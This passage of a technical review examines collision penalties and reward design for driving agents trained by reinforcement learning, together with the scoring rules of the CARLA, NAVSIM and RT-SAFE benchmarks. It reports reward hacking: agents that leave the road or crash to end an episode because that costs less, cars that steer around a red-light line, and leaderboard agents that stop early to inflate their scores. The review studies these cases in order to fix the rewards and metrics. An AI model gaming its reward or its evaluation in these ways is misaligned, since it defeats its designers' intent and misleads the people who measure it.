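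In preliminary tests in CARLA, the same kind of additive reward made driving worse, because a stationary car gets perfect scores for speed, comfort and time to collision. Adding the terms worked in nuPlan mainly because the car starts each run at the speed of the recorded human driver, which makes an agent less likely to learn to stand still. Recorded traffic may also hit a car that stops, which further discourages standing still.

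### Penalising danger before contact

In *Balancing Progress and Safety*, Abouelazm, Michel and colleagues (2025) kept the collision penalty unchanged and added a penalty for getting into danger. They trained three agents in CARLA to cross junctions without traffic lights, then tested them at three junctions not used in training. All three agents had the same network, learning settings and number of training steps.

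All three agents also had the same terminal rewards. A collision subtracted between 25 and 50 points depending on speed, leaving the road subtracted 50, and reaching the goal earned 25 or 50. The basic agent's other rewards covered only progress and traffic rules. The second agent's reward added terms for speed, lane position and comfort, and the third agent's had all of these plus a risk penalty.

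Half of the risk penalty depends on fixed clearances of 2 metres ahead and 0.5 metres to the side. The other half depends on how much room the car needs in a bad case, in which it accelerates at rate a for a reaction time ρ and then brakes gently at rate b:

distance = vρ + ½aρ² + (v + aρ)²/(2b)

With their values of 0.3 seconds, 6 m/s² and 4 m/s², a car approaching a stationary obstacle at 4 metres per second needs about 5.7 metres of clearance. If the obstacle is a vehicle moving in the same direction, the formula subtracts the distance in which that vehicle could stop. For vehicles on crossing paths, the penalty instead depends on the time to collision and starts at seven seconds.

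The risk penalty and the progress reward both have a maximum of 1 per step, so driving at top speed at the highest risk earns a net reward of zero.

Traffic density is the share of the maximum number of vehicles and obstacles in the scene:

| Result | Traffic density | Basic reward | With driving style and comfort | With risk penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reached the goal | 0.5 | 34.2% | 64.0% | 73.1% |
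| | 0.75 | 26.6% | 45.5% | 60.6% |
| | 1.0 | 21.2% | 36.3% | 48.4% |
| Collided | 0.5 | 42.5% | 35.5% | 19.6% |
| | 0.75 | 55.6% | 53.9% | 30.5% |
| | 1.0 | 61.9% | 62.7% | 38.8% |
| Left the road | 0.5 | 23.2% | 0.2% | 7.3% |
| | 0.75 | 17.7% | 0.1% | 8.9% |
| | 1.0 | 16.7% | 0.0% | 12.8% |

Adding the terms for driving style and comfort kept the car on the road but made no real difference to collisions in the heaviest traffic. The risk penalty reduced collisions by 21 percentage points on average, or by 38% to 45% relative to the second agent. Almost no runs timed out and the car's average speed stayed about the same, so the reduction didn't come from the car standing still.

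Road departures rose by almost 10 percentage points on average, offsetting nearly half of the reduction in collisions. The risk penalty covers vehicles and obstacles but not the edge of the road, so the agent can reduce the penalty by steering towards the edge. The experiment doesn't show that the increase in departures in heavy traffic was a necessary trade-off, although Abouelazm and colleagues describe it as one. A similar penalty for approaching the edge might have prevented some of the departures.

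This is the most direct evidence here that an earlier penalty can reduce collisions when the collision penalty stays fixed. The evidence is still limited because the rates include no measure of variation between training runs, and even the best agent crashed in over a third of runs in heavy traffic.

### What counts as a simple reward

In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, as described earlier, the self-play agent with a complex reward had a wider gap between familiar and rule-based traffic than the one with a simple reward. Jaeger and colleagues argue for simple rewards, but they mean something different by "simple", so this result may not support their case.

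The simple reward in *Beyond Self-Play and Scale* leaves out comfort and lane position. Jaeger and colleagues include both, but use them to reduce the reward for progress, so the agent cannot earn points from them while standing still.

The difference is visible in nuPlan with reactive traffic. These are the benchmark's scores out of 100, where higher is better, for agents that learned on each reward:

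| Agent's reward | Avoiding at-fault collisions | Comfort | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision, off-road and goal terms only | 91.5 | 39.2 | 67.2 |
| Route completion with penalty factors | 97.1 | 88.6 | 90.6 |

The comparison isn't controlled, because the first agent learned by self-play in a different simulator, while the second trained in nuPlan with the same kind of traffic as in the test. The comfort scores are the least surprising result, since the first agent had no incentive to drive smoothly.

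### Varying only the collision penalty

These five experiments remove penalties, add new ones or replace the whole reward. None trains the same driving agent at a series of collision penalties and reports both collisions and completed trips for each penalty. The Tartu self-play study comes closest because it sampled many weights, but collisions there also depended on the other car's weight.

The reward used by Jaeger and colleagues would suit such a test well, because T is separate from the rest of the reward. A researcher could train agents with T at 0, 1, 10 and 100 for collisions and keep the rules for ending episodes the same. The proofs suggest that collisions should stop falling once T is large enough. The arithmetic for agents early in training suggests that they might stop driving at a T of 10 or more, unless they start from a policy that already drives fairly well.

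The test would need about 2,300 trips for each penalty to tell a crash rate of 1% from one of 2% with reasonable confidence, even before allowing for differences between training runs. Jaeger and colleagues' usual evaluation, with five training runs tested three times on 36 routes, gives 540 trips. The series would also be worth repeating at a second mini-batch size, because changing that setting alone reversed the ranking of the two rewards in the comparison with Roach.

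## Agents that choose the cheaper hazard

Developers sometimes find that an agent has circumvented a penalty in a way they had not planned to study. They report observations from simulators, without controls, and seldom state how often the behaviour occurred or in how many training runs.

The published cases are probably not typical, because a designer who sees a car exploiting the reward will usually change the reward before publishing. Knox and colleagues saw no blatantly catastrophic loopholes in the driving papers they audited, and suspected that designers had removed any by trial and error. They did find one mild case, in which a racing agent kept to the centre of the track because its reward encouraged this, even where another line was better.

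Li and colleagues, unusually, describe the designs they abandoned. Before settling on a penalty of 10 for every unsafe event, they tried penalizing collisions more than lesser events. Their agents then drove off the road, which carried a smaller penalty, instead of learning to avoid the collision. Li and colleagues call this reward hacking, the usual term for earning a good score in a way the designer didn't intend. They don't report the weights they tried or how often this happened.

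### When leaving the road is cheaper

Suppose a car is heading for an obstacle. If it stays on the road, it collides with probability p and receives a penalty of W_c. If it swerves, it avoids the collision but certainly leaves the road, for a penalty of W_o. Leaving the road is cheaper when

p × W_c > W_o, or p > W_o/W_c

With weights of 10 and 2, the swerve is cheaper whenever the probability of a collision is above 20%.

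With Hu and colleagues' weights, this threshold is 21% for one step off the road and 86% for four steps. *DiDrive* (2026), which trains a driving agent without letting it gather new experience, penalises both events by 100. Because the penalties are equal, leaving the road never has a lower expected penalty than risking a collision. *DiDrive* says that severe penalties like these are needed to prevent reward hacking, but severity alone would not prevent this form of it. Penalties of 1,000 for a collision and 100 for leaving the road would be at least as severe, yet leaving the road would have the lower expected penalty at any collision probability above 10%.

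The return that the car would lose by ending the episode also matters. Call it F. If both events end the episode, the condition becomes

p > (W_o + F)/(W_c + F)

With weights of 10 for a collision and 2 for leaving the road, F = 20 raises the threshold from 20% to 73%. Jaeger and colleagues penalise a collision by 1 and leaving the road by nothing, but both events end the episode. With about 5 points of reward still to come, leaving the road gives a higher expected return only if a collision is more than 83% likely. If leaving the road doesn't end the episode, F drops out of the numerator, and the threshold in the first example falls to 7%.

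Constrained training can lower the threshold as it goes along. The Lagrange multiplier λ scales both costs but not the lost reward:

p > (λW_o + F)/(λW_c + F)

With the same numbers, the threshold is 96% at λ = 0.1, 73% at λ = 1 and 33% at λ = 10. If the agent can't meet the cost limit, λ keeps rising, so an agent that at first had no reason to leave the road may have one later in training.

### Exploitation or harm reduction

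A good driver would swerve onto empty grass if a collision were otherwise likely. Merola, Falchi and colleagues (2022), in *Reinforced Damage Minimization in Critical Events for Self-driving Vehicles*, say that steering onto an empty pavement may be acceptable to avoid a crash. They trained an agent in CARLA only for emergencies, such as a car ahead braking suddenly or an oncoming car losing control. They penalise collisions in proportion to the force of the impact. They list no fixed penalty for leaving the road, but they do penalise the agent for steering further away from the road's direction once the car is past a certain angle.

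Their agent takes over after the emergency has begun, in episodes that last six seconds, so it cannot prevent the emergency by driving more carefully beforehand. Li and colleagues' agents drove the whole way, so they could often have avoided both hazards by slowing down earlier. Avoiding both would have incurred no penalty, so it would have scored better than leaving the road under any positive weights.

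This makes "reward hacking" a slightly misleading name for what they saw. Knox and colleagues propose testing for loopholes by comparing the unwanted drive with a minimally corrected one. If the corrected car brakes in time, it scores higher than the car that left the road, unless braking loses a lot of progress. By that test, the agent has mostly failed to learn the higher-scoring drive. If the correction only keeps the car on the road and it crashes, leaving the road scores higher, but then leaving was probably the right thing to do.

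The weights can still stop the agent from learning, because the probability p in the condition depends on how well the agent drives. Suppose a novice that stays on the road collides 60% of the time, while a skilled agent would collide 2% of the time. With weights of 10 for a collision and 2 for leaving the road, the average penalty for staying is 6 for the novice and 0.2 for the skilled agent, so the novice does better by leaving. If it leaves every time, the episode ends before it has practised braking, and its estimate of p stays near 60%.

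Li and colleagues found the problem especially severe when the car needed a series of actions to avoid the collision. They limited its acceleration and braking to 6.5 metres per second squared and had the agent make a decision every 0.25 seconds. Stopping from 15 metres per second then takes 2.3 seconds, or about ten consecutive decisions to brake. An agent that brakes at random half the time would stop this way about once in a thousand attempts, and would discover swerving much sooner. In the simulator's default settings, the car can stop from top speed in a tenth of a second, so the agent could avoid the collision with a single random braking action.

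Equal penalties remove the trap because staying on the road has a lower average penalty than leaving it whenever p is below 1. The novice's average penalty is 6 for staying and 10 for leaving, so it stays and gets to practise.

Equal penalties for collisions and leaving the road give the trained agent no incentive to swerve, even when swerving is sensible. If both penalties are 10 and the agent has a 90% chance of hitting a pedestrian, staying on the road has an expected penalty of 9, while driving onto empty grass has a penalty of 10. Equal penalties may help with training, but they don't reflect the harm each outcome does. A designer could start with equal penalties and lower the one for leaving the road once the agent can brake reliably, much as Knox and colleagues suggest raising the collision weight during training. Li and colleagues describe no such schedule.

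*Beyond Policy Support* (2026) scores driving in 3.2-second stretches and gives a flat −5 to any stretch in which the car collides or goes more than half a metre outside the drivable area. Smaller excursions only reduce the reward. The car can therefore swerve slightly off the road to avoid a crash, but going further off gets the same −5 as a collision.

### Results with one cost for every unsafe event

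Li and colleagues' final design gives a reward of 1 for each metre travelled and 30 for reaching the goal. It deducts 10 for a collision, leaving the road, driving on the wrong side or straying off the route. All of these end the episode except straying off the route.

As described earlier, they trained each algorithm only once and tested it in 2,000 runs of each scenario. COX-Q is their own algorithm. TQC-ORAC is their adaptation of a rival that explores in a different way, trained with the same costs. The last column counts each collision and road departure as 10:

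| Scenario | Algorithm | Collisions | Left the road | Timeouts | Average cost per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overtaking | COX-Q | 99 | 4 | 0 | 0.515 |
| | TQC-ORAC | 97 | 3 | 887 | 0.500 |
| Intersection | COX-Q | 12 | 2 | 0 | 0.070 |
| | TQC-ORAC | 18 | 1 | 12 | 0.095 |
| T-junction | COX-Q | 21 | 0 | 5 | 0.105 |
| | TQC-ORAC | 28 | 5 | 86 | 0.165 |

COX-Q's average cost was well above the limit of 0.01 in every scenario, and about ten times the limit at the T-junction. The algorithm itself uses an even stricter limit. Because the learned costs are discounted (γ = 0.975), Li and colleagues convert 0.01 to about 0.0017, assuming the cost is spread evenly over the 240 decisions of a full episode. A collision ten seconds ahead has a discounted cost of 3.6, so the converted limit allows about a 1 in 2,200 chance of one.

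TQC-ORAC and COX-Q have almost equal costs in overtaking because TQC-ORAC's timeouts add no cost. Among episodes that didn't time out, TQC-ORAC had one collision for every ten successes, compared with one for every 19 for COX-Q. COX-Q also had about half as many collisions and road departures during training (1,665 against 3,215). Each method was trained only once, so some of these differences could be luck.

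Road departures were rare for both algorithms, but the results can't show how much the equal costs helped, because every algorithm in the test had them. Another algorithm, CPPOPID, left the road 96 times in the overtaking scenario. The high number of collisions in overtaking is also partly due to the simulated traffic, which changes lanes instantly and without signalling, making some collisions very hard to avoid whatever the costs.

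Li and colleagues also tried penalizing danger before contact, using time to collision and a risk field around the car. Their agents learned faster at first but ended up performing worse than with the simple penalty. Abouelazm and colleagues found the opposite, with a risk penalty cutting collisions by more than a third. Their result deserves more weight because they kept everything else the same, though the two studies also used different simulators and learning methods.

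### Crashing to end the episode

A collision can itself be the cheaper hazard, as for the blocked car that Abouelazm and colleagues describe. Suppose the car loses 0.5 at every step while it waits. With γ = 0.99, waiting forever costs

0.5/(1 − 0.99) = 50

If a collision costs 20 and ends the episode, crashing is cheaper by 30 points.

An agent has more reason to wait if it expects the road to clear. If it expects no reward after the delay, crashing gives a higher return than waiting once the delay reaches 51 steps. If it expects a return of 30 from the rest of the drive, it should wait up to 97 steps. An untrained agent expects little return, so it is the most likely to crash to end the delay.

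Most tasks in highway-env, a simple highway simulator, don't allow negative rewards. Farama Foundation's *Rewards* explains that with negative rewards, an agent that can't find a satisfactory course may prefer to end the episode by causing a collision. The simulator therefore rescales its rewards to lie between 0 and 1. *Rewards* presents this as a design rule and doesn't describe a particular agent that behaved this way.

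Adding a constant to every reward can change the best policy when the agent can affect how long an episode lasts, as it can here by crashing. In the example, adding 0.5 to every reward makes waiting worth 0 and crashing −19.5, so waiting becomes the better choice. The same explanation is therefore wrong to claim that such a shift leaves the best policy unchanged. If it did, there would be no point in forbidding negative rewards.

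highway-env makes an exception for its parking task, where the reward at each step is minus the car's distance from the target position, speed and heading. If a collision ends the episode there, its penalty has to exceed everything the car could still lose by carrying on.

The underlying problem is that learning algorithms usually assign a value of zero to everything after an episode ends. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function at Terminal State for Temporal-difference Learning with Mis-designed Reward* (2023) points out that when every reward is negative, zero is better than anything the agent could get by continuing. *DERAIL* (2020), a set of small diagnostic tasks, includes an example with three states. The agent can move back and forth between two of them until time runs out, or go to the third and end the episode. If every reward is −1, it does best by ending the episode immediately.

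Driving is harder because an episode can end well or badly. *Addressing reward bias in Adversarial Imitation Learning with neutral reward functions* (2020) reports that one method of learning from demonstrations, using rewards that were always negative, failed when a task had several possible endings. The agent could avoid further negative rewards by ending the episode without completing the task. None of this work involves cars, but hitting a wall also ends a driving episode without reaching the goal.

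*SceneFactory* (2026), a driving simulator, illustrates how to check whether an agent could score higher by colliding early. It penalises a collision by 6 and a crash by 10, and either one removes the car and stops all later penalties. It also penalises speeds below 1 metre per second, to stop agents from learning to sit and wait. An episode can last 1,500 steps, so without discounting, an idle penalty above 0.004 per step could add up to more than the collision penalty. The goal bonus of 45 still makes driving on the better choice as long as the car has a fair chance of arriving.

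Li and colleagues' final design may have a similar problem. If the penalty for leaving the route applies again at every decision, a car that can't get back quickly would receive a smaller total penalty by crashing.

A designer can fix this by making the terminal penalty larger than anything the car could still lose. In the first example, the penalty would have to be more than 50. *Intentionally-underestimated Value Function* instead sets a deliberately low value for what follows the end of an episode. For driving, this should apply to crashes but not to reaching the goal, or the agent might avoid arriving.

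Another option is to let the episode continue. In *Scaling Self-Play for End-to-End Driving* (2026), a car that collides, leaves the road or runs a red light stops and stays in the scene. If the penalty of 0.5 per step continues, the total penalty for a crash is about 70 instead of 20, and waiting again has the lower penalty. Cornelisse and colleagues consider stopping the car the closest match to a real collision, though the other cars then have to learn to drive around the wrecks. Li and colleagues let episodes continue after unsafe events and found that cars could stay off the road for a long time, which filled the training data with useless experience.

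### Driving around a red light

In the Tartu self-play study, some cars found a way to pass a red light without a penalty. Sisask and colleagues represent each traffic light as a coloured line across the lane that enters the junction, and penalise a car for crossing it on red. The line doesn't extend across the oncoming lane, so these cars steered into that lane, went around the end of the line and drove into the junction.

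Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations in CARLA and attributed 16% of them to the agent choosing the hazard with the smaller penalty. They estimate that in the other 84%, the car had already crossed the stop line when the light turned red. CARLA counts this as a violation if the car isn't yet fully inside the junction, but their training penalised only touching the line while the light was red.

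No weight on the line would stop a car from going around it. These are the approximate losses with every weight at its maximum, as in their tests:

| Choice at the red light | Loss |
|---|---|
| Cross the line | 1 |
| Wait ten seconds | up to 0.5 |
| Spend one second in the oncoming lane | about 0.25, plus the risk of a collision |

The last row assumes that the simulator penalises the car for driving the wrong way, which it detects by comparing the car's heading with the direction of the oncoming lane. Raising the red-light weight from 1 to 10 would change only the first row, and it might make a car that used to cross the line switch to the oncoming lane, which is more dangerous. A heavier wrong-way penalty would discourage this detour, but it would also discourage passing a parked vehicle, and running the red light that way would still carry no penalty of its own.

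The gap in the line may not be the whole explanation. The Gigaflow policy had almost no red-light violations on the same three benchmarks (0.00 to 0.04 on CARLA's scale, against 2.20 to 3.66 for the better Tartu model). As far as Sisask and colleagues know, Gigaflow modelled traffic lights and the red-light penalty in much the same way. They don't know why its policy behaved differently.

They suggest an additional penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, whichever lane the car used to enter. The rule would need an exception for cars that entered legally and were still crossing when the light changed. Otherwise, it would penalise them for clearing the junction, and some might learn to stop in the middle of it. Jaeger and colleagues' definition penalises a car for entering the junction while its own light is red, which avoids both problems, at least as worded.

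## Severity coefficients in driving benchmarks

Researchers usually compare trained agents by their benchmark scores, which also contain severity weights. Some training signals copy them, including Jaeger and colleagues' additive reward for nuPlan. *iPad* (2025), a system that proposes several paths for the car, calculates scores from another benchmark, NAVSIM, during training and uses them as training targets. The benchmark's weights then affect how the agent drives as well as how it ranks.

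### CARLA's coefficients

CARLA's public leaderboard sends agents along fixed routes through simulated towns. The driving score for a route is the percentage completed, multiplied by an infraction penalty that starts at 1. In CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 1.0*, each infraction multiplies the penalty by a fixed factor. CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.0* keeps these factors and adds one for failing to yield to an emergency vehicle. The current rules, in CARLA's *Evaluation Criteria for the Leaderboard 2.1*, add up coefficients instead:

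penalty = 1 / (1 + Σ coefficient × number of infractions)

The last two columns show how many of each infraction lower the score as much as one collision with a pedestrian:

| Infraction | Old factor | New coefficient | Equal to one pedestrian, old | Equal to one pedestrian, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hitting a pedestrian | 0.50 | 1.00 | 1 | 1 |
| Hitting a vehicle | 0.60 | 0.70 | 1.4 | 1.4 |
| Hitting a static object | 0.65 | 0.60 | 1.6 | 1.7 |
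| Running a red light | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Not yielding to an emergency vehicle | 0.70 | 0.40 | 1.9 | 2.5 |
| Running a stop sign | 0.80 | 0.25 | 3.1 | 4 |

Under the old rules, hitting a pedestrian leaves 0.5 of the score. Four stop-sign violations leave less (0.8⁴ = 0.41), as does running two red lights (0.49). Under the new rules, four stop-sign violations reduce the score exactly as much as hitting one pedestrian.

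The two formulas give almost the same penalty for a single infraction but differ more when there are several. A car that completes its route but hits five pedestrians scores 3.1 under the old formula and 16.7 under the new one. Under both, hitting the first pedestrian lowers the score by 50 points and hitting the fifth lowers it by only about 3, so another crash has little effect on the score of a car that has already crashed several times.

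The coefficients follow CARLA's order of severity but, unlike weights based on crash costs, ignore speed and injury. Hitting a pedestrian counts 1.4 times as much as hitting a vehicle, regardless of the car's speed.

Under the new rules, driving too slowly can lower the score more than hitting a pedestrian. Each quarter of the route on which the car fails to keep up with nearby traffic adds a penalty of up to 0.4, so four slow quarters can add 1.6 and reduce a perfect score to 38, compared with 50 for hitting a pedestrian. CARLA penalizes leaving the road by cancelling the credit for the part of the route driven off-road, rather than by applying a coefficient, so driving a stretch on the pavement scores the same as not driving it.

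### When stopping early beats finishing

Under the old formula, some cars could score higher by stopping before the end of the route. Suppose a car has completed 60% of a route without an infraction, and infractions on the rest would multiply its score by 0.5 on average. It scores 60 if it stops and an average of 50 if it finishes. Earlier infractions would reduce both scores by the same factor, so they don't affect the choice. Stopping is better whenever the fraction completed is larger than the average factor for the rest of the route.

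Zimmerlin, Beißwenger and colleagues (2024), in *Hidden Biases of End-to-End Driving Datasets*, worked out the best place to stop for a car that commits infractions at a steady rate. Let I be the factor by which infractions reduce the score per kilometre, L the length of the route and x the fraction completed. The expected score is roughly

DS(x) = 100 · x · I^(xL)

Setting the derivative to zero gives the best distance:

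xL = −1 / ln I

For their own agent, they estimated I = 0.43, so the agent should stop after 1.18 kilometres, or 11.5% of a 10.3-kilometre route. The best stopping distance doesn't depend on the length of the route. On this route, stopping early improves the score whenever I is below 0.907, which corresponds to about two vehicle collisions or running three red lights over the whole route.

The formula uses average infraction rates. If infractions happen at random, some runs have none, which raises the average score for driving further. If all the infractions behind I = 0.43 were random vehicle collisions, the best distance would be about 1.5 kilometres.

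Zimmerlin and colleagues made their agent stop after 1.5 kilometres, because their estimates were uncertain. They tested it on 20 long routes in a simulated town:

| Agent | Route completed | Infraction penalty | Driving score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drives on | 68.5% | 0.04 | 0.96 |
| Stops after 1.5 km | 11.5% | 0.43 | 5.10 |

The score rose fivefold although the agent drove no better. The best agent that Zimmerlin and colleagues list for the leaderboard's secret test routes scored 6.9 and completed 18.1% of the distance. They infer that every good submission stopped early, either explicitly or implicitly. We can't tell which from low completion alone, since a car that gets stuck also stops early.

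One proposal was to calculate the penalty from infractions per kilometre instead of total infractions, so that the score rises in proportion to the distance driven. The CARLA team chose a different fix in version 2.1 of its leaderboard, introduced in March 2025. The team said participants had been looking for the best moment to stop instead of improving their agents, and that the new "linear" penalty would make this strategy useless.

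Only the sum in the denominator is linear. If a car's infractions would add up to a over the whole route, its score after a fraction x is about

100x / (1 + ax)

This score always rises with x, so a car with a steady infraction rate scores highest by finishing. But the gain can be small. With a = 10, the car scores 8.3 at the halfway point and 9.1 at the end.

Stopping early can still raise the score when the danger is unevenly spread along the route. A car that has completed 60% of the route without an infraction, but is sure to hit another vehicle on the remaining 40%, scores 60 if it stops and 58.8 if it finishes. If it had already hit three pedestrians, it would score 15 by stopping and 21 by finishing. So the new formula removes the incentive to stop early if a car crashes often, but not if it has driven without infractions and has a difficult junction ahead.

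### Different drivers with the same score

Sisask and colleagues tested two of their Tartu self-play policies on the testing routes of Leaderboard 1.0. The policies used different kinds of neural network, Deep Sets and a Transformer. Their driving scores were almost equal:

| | Deep Sets | Transformer |
|---|---|---|
| Driving score | 30 | 29 |
| Average share of the route completed | 56% | 84% |
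| Infraction penalty | 0.60 | 0.41 |
| Pedestrian collisions per km | 0.03 | 0.00 |
| Vehicle collisions per km | 0.16 | 0.02 |
| Static collisions per km | 0.26 | 0.11 |
| Red-light violations per km | 1.18 | 2.20 |
| Stop-sign violations per km | 0.55 | 0.73 |

The Transformer hit other vehicles an eighth as often and drove much further, but it ran nearly twice as many red lights. With the old factors, the red-light violations in each kilometre multiply its score by 0.7^2.20, or about 0.46, while the vehicle collisions multiply it by 0.99.

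The factor per kilometre for all five kinds of infraction is about 0.47 for Deep Sets and 0.37 for the Transformer. Without red-light infractions, the factors would be 0.71 and 0.80, putting the Transformer ahead. Deep Sets also benefited from getting blocked about four times as often per kilometre, because a stationary car doesn't run red lights.

Most of the red-light violations came from a difference in definitions. About 84% of those inspected for the Transformer happened after the car had crossed the stop line, which the rule it was trained on doesn't count as a violation. If the same share applies on these routes, the Transformer had about 0.35 violations per kilometre under that rule, and its overall factor would rise from 0.37 to 0.71 per kilometre. Nobody inspected the Deep Sets violations in the same way, so a fair corrected comparison isn't possible.

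The stop-sign count also mixes very different events. Sisask and colleagues watched 117 violations and found that in 62% there was no other vehicle at the junction, or none that the car had to deal with. In 24%, the car stopped before or after the sign to let another vehicle pass. In the remaining 14%, it didn't stop and created a dangerous situation. Each violation gets the same coefficient, 0.80. Training didn't penalize the policies for passing a stop line, because the Tartu map doesn't distinguish stop signs from yield signs.

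CARLA's rules also penalize the agent for collisions caused by someone else. Of the Transformer's 15 vehicle collisions across three benchmarks, three happened when a car hit it from behind and one when a car drove towards it in the wrong lane. In a fifth collision, the vehicles were already in contact when the route began.

### When one collision sets the score to zero

nuPlan and NAVSIM replay real traffic scenes in simulation and only penalise collisions that are the car's fault. In NAVSIM, the other road users follow their recorded paths and can't react, so blaming the car for every contact would be unfair. But the benchmark can then overlook an agent that stopped for no good reason and was hit.

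*PlanWAM* (2026) gives the score for a four-second scene in the first version of NAVSIM:

score = NC × DAC × (5 TTC + 5 EP + 2 C) / 12

The terms cover collisions (NC), staying in the drivable area (DAC), time to collision (TTC), progress (EP) and comfort (C), and each lies between 0 and 1. According to *FlowR2A* (2026), NC is 0 after an at-fault collision with another road user and 0.5 after one with a static object. DAC is 0 if any corner of the car ever leaves the drivable area. TTC is 0 if the car comes within one second of a collision at current speeds.

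These are the scores for different faults, assuming that the other terms are perfect:

| What happens in the scene | Score |
|---|---|
| Hits a pedestrian | 0 |
| One corner leaves the drivable area | 0 |
| Hits a static object | 0.5 at most |
| Comes within one second of a collision | 0.58 |
| Stands still throughout | 0.58 |
| No faults | 1 |

The score for hitting a static object would probably be 0.29, because the car would also fail the time-to-collision check.

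Multiplying terms prevents a smooth ride from offsetting a serious failure. *Driving on Registers* (2026) distinguishes multiplied terms, which zero the score after one failure, from added terms, which allow trade-offs. But zero is the lowest possible score, so a car with one corner over a kerb can get the same score as a car that kills a pedestrian.

Scoring a collision as zero rules out trade-offs only within a scene. The benchmark averages over scenes, so good scores in other scenes can still offset a collision. Suppose an agent drives perfectly except that it causes a collision in a fraction p of scenes. Its average score is 1 − p, while a car that always stands still scores 7/12. Driving therefore scores higher as long as p is below about 42%. At that break-even point, the agent has only 1.4 successful scenes per crash.

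The second version of NAVSIM is a little stricter. Driving in the wrong direction and running a red light also multiply the score, and the remaining terms are

[5 (EP + TTC) + 2 (LK + HC + EC)] / 16

where LK is lane keeping, and HC and EC measure comfort. A car that stands still can score 11/16, so driving is better only if fewer than 31% of scenes end in a collision, or about 2.2 successes per crash.

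This version also doesn't penalize the agent for most faults that the recorded human driver committed in the same scene. That makes sense if the human had to cross a line to get around a parked lorry, but it also lets the agent run a red light without losing points if the human ran it. *Vault* (2026) reports separate scores from the original program and a corrected one, and compares agents only on scores from the same program.

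Gu, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Agent-driven Long-tail Simulation for Autonomous Driving*, show how much a planner's overall nuPlan score can fall when any run with an at-fault collision scores zero. They took recorded scenes and added people and vehicles controlled by language models, such as a pedestrian who behaves unexpectedly. The planner that made the most progress (0.935) had a safety score of 0.425 and scored only 0.373 overall. A simple rule-based planner made less progress (0.818) but scored 0.409 overall because it was safer.

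Planners with similar overall scores can still differ widely in progress and safety. Two of the other planners scored 0.242 and 0.258 overall, but one made progress of 0.890 and the other 0.604. The one that made more progress had the lower safety score, 0.301 against 0.432.

### Paying for a collision in lost time

*RT-SAFE* (Xu, Ren and colleagues, 2026) treats some collisions as delays. The benchmark simulates a delivery robot on pavements and crossings rather than a car. Vision-language models control the robot, and in the main tests the simulation keeps running while the model computes each move.

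If the robot touches a pedestrian, an object or a building during an action, it loses six seconds to recovery, enough time to travel 12 metres at its normal speed of 2 metres per second. Hitting a building adds another three seconds, and the run ends if three decisions in a row lead to hitting a building. Any collision with a vehicle ends the run immediately because Xu and colleagues consider it unrecoverable.

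They chose a time penalty because a robot that falls can get up and continue, but this takes time. The six seconds are a benchmark setting, not a measurement of harm. A delay also reflects only the collision's effect on the delivery, not its effect on the pedestrian.

The six-second delay has little effect on the benchmark's results. The benchmark limits the number of decisions in a run but not the elapsed time, and it measures efficiency by distance. So a robot that reaches its destination counts as successful however many delays it had. The delay can affect results indirectly, because more people may bump into the robot while it recovers. Contacts that happen while the model is computing cause no delay, and these made up 84% of collisions in the hardest setting.

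To avoid hiding collisions, Xu and colleagues report a separate rate of safe success, which requires arriving without any collision, hazard or traffic violation. Across eight models, 94.4% of runs reached the destination, but only 0.7% did so safely. However, this rate does not distinguish a run that brushes a ball once from one that hits people dozens of times.

They also calculate a safety score for comparing how long the models think:

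score = −(C + H + 10V) / N

C is the number of collisions, H the number of hazards such as oil or water that the robot touched, V the number of traffic violations and N the number of runs. Running one red light counts as much as ten collisions. A collision with a vehicle counts as 1, even though it ends the run and prevents further collisions.

Xu and colleagues count each violation as 10 collisions. They say they chose this factor themselves and didn't calibrate it to physical harm, and they didn't test other values. Its effect on the total penalty depends on the setting. In the hardest real-time tests, the models averaged 40.7 collisions and 0.18 violations per run, so violations made up only about 4% of the penalty. When the simulation paused while the models computed their responses, they averaged 3.3 collisions and 0.22 violations, and violations made up about 40%.

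The reward for reinforcement learning uses different weights again. It subtracts 10 for a collision during an action, 5 for one during thinking and 0.1 for each second. If a collision during an action causes a six-second delay, the delay adds only 0.6 to the penalty of 10. The reward also subtracts 10 for a traffic violation, the same as for a collision during an action, whereas the safety score counts one such collision as ten violations.
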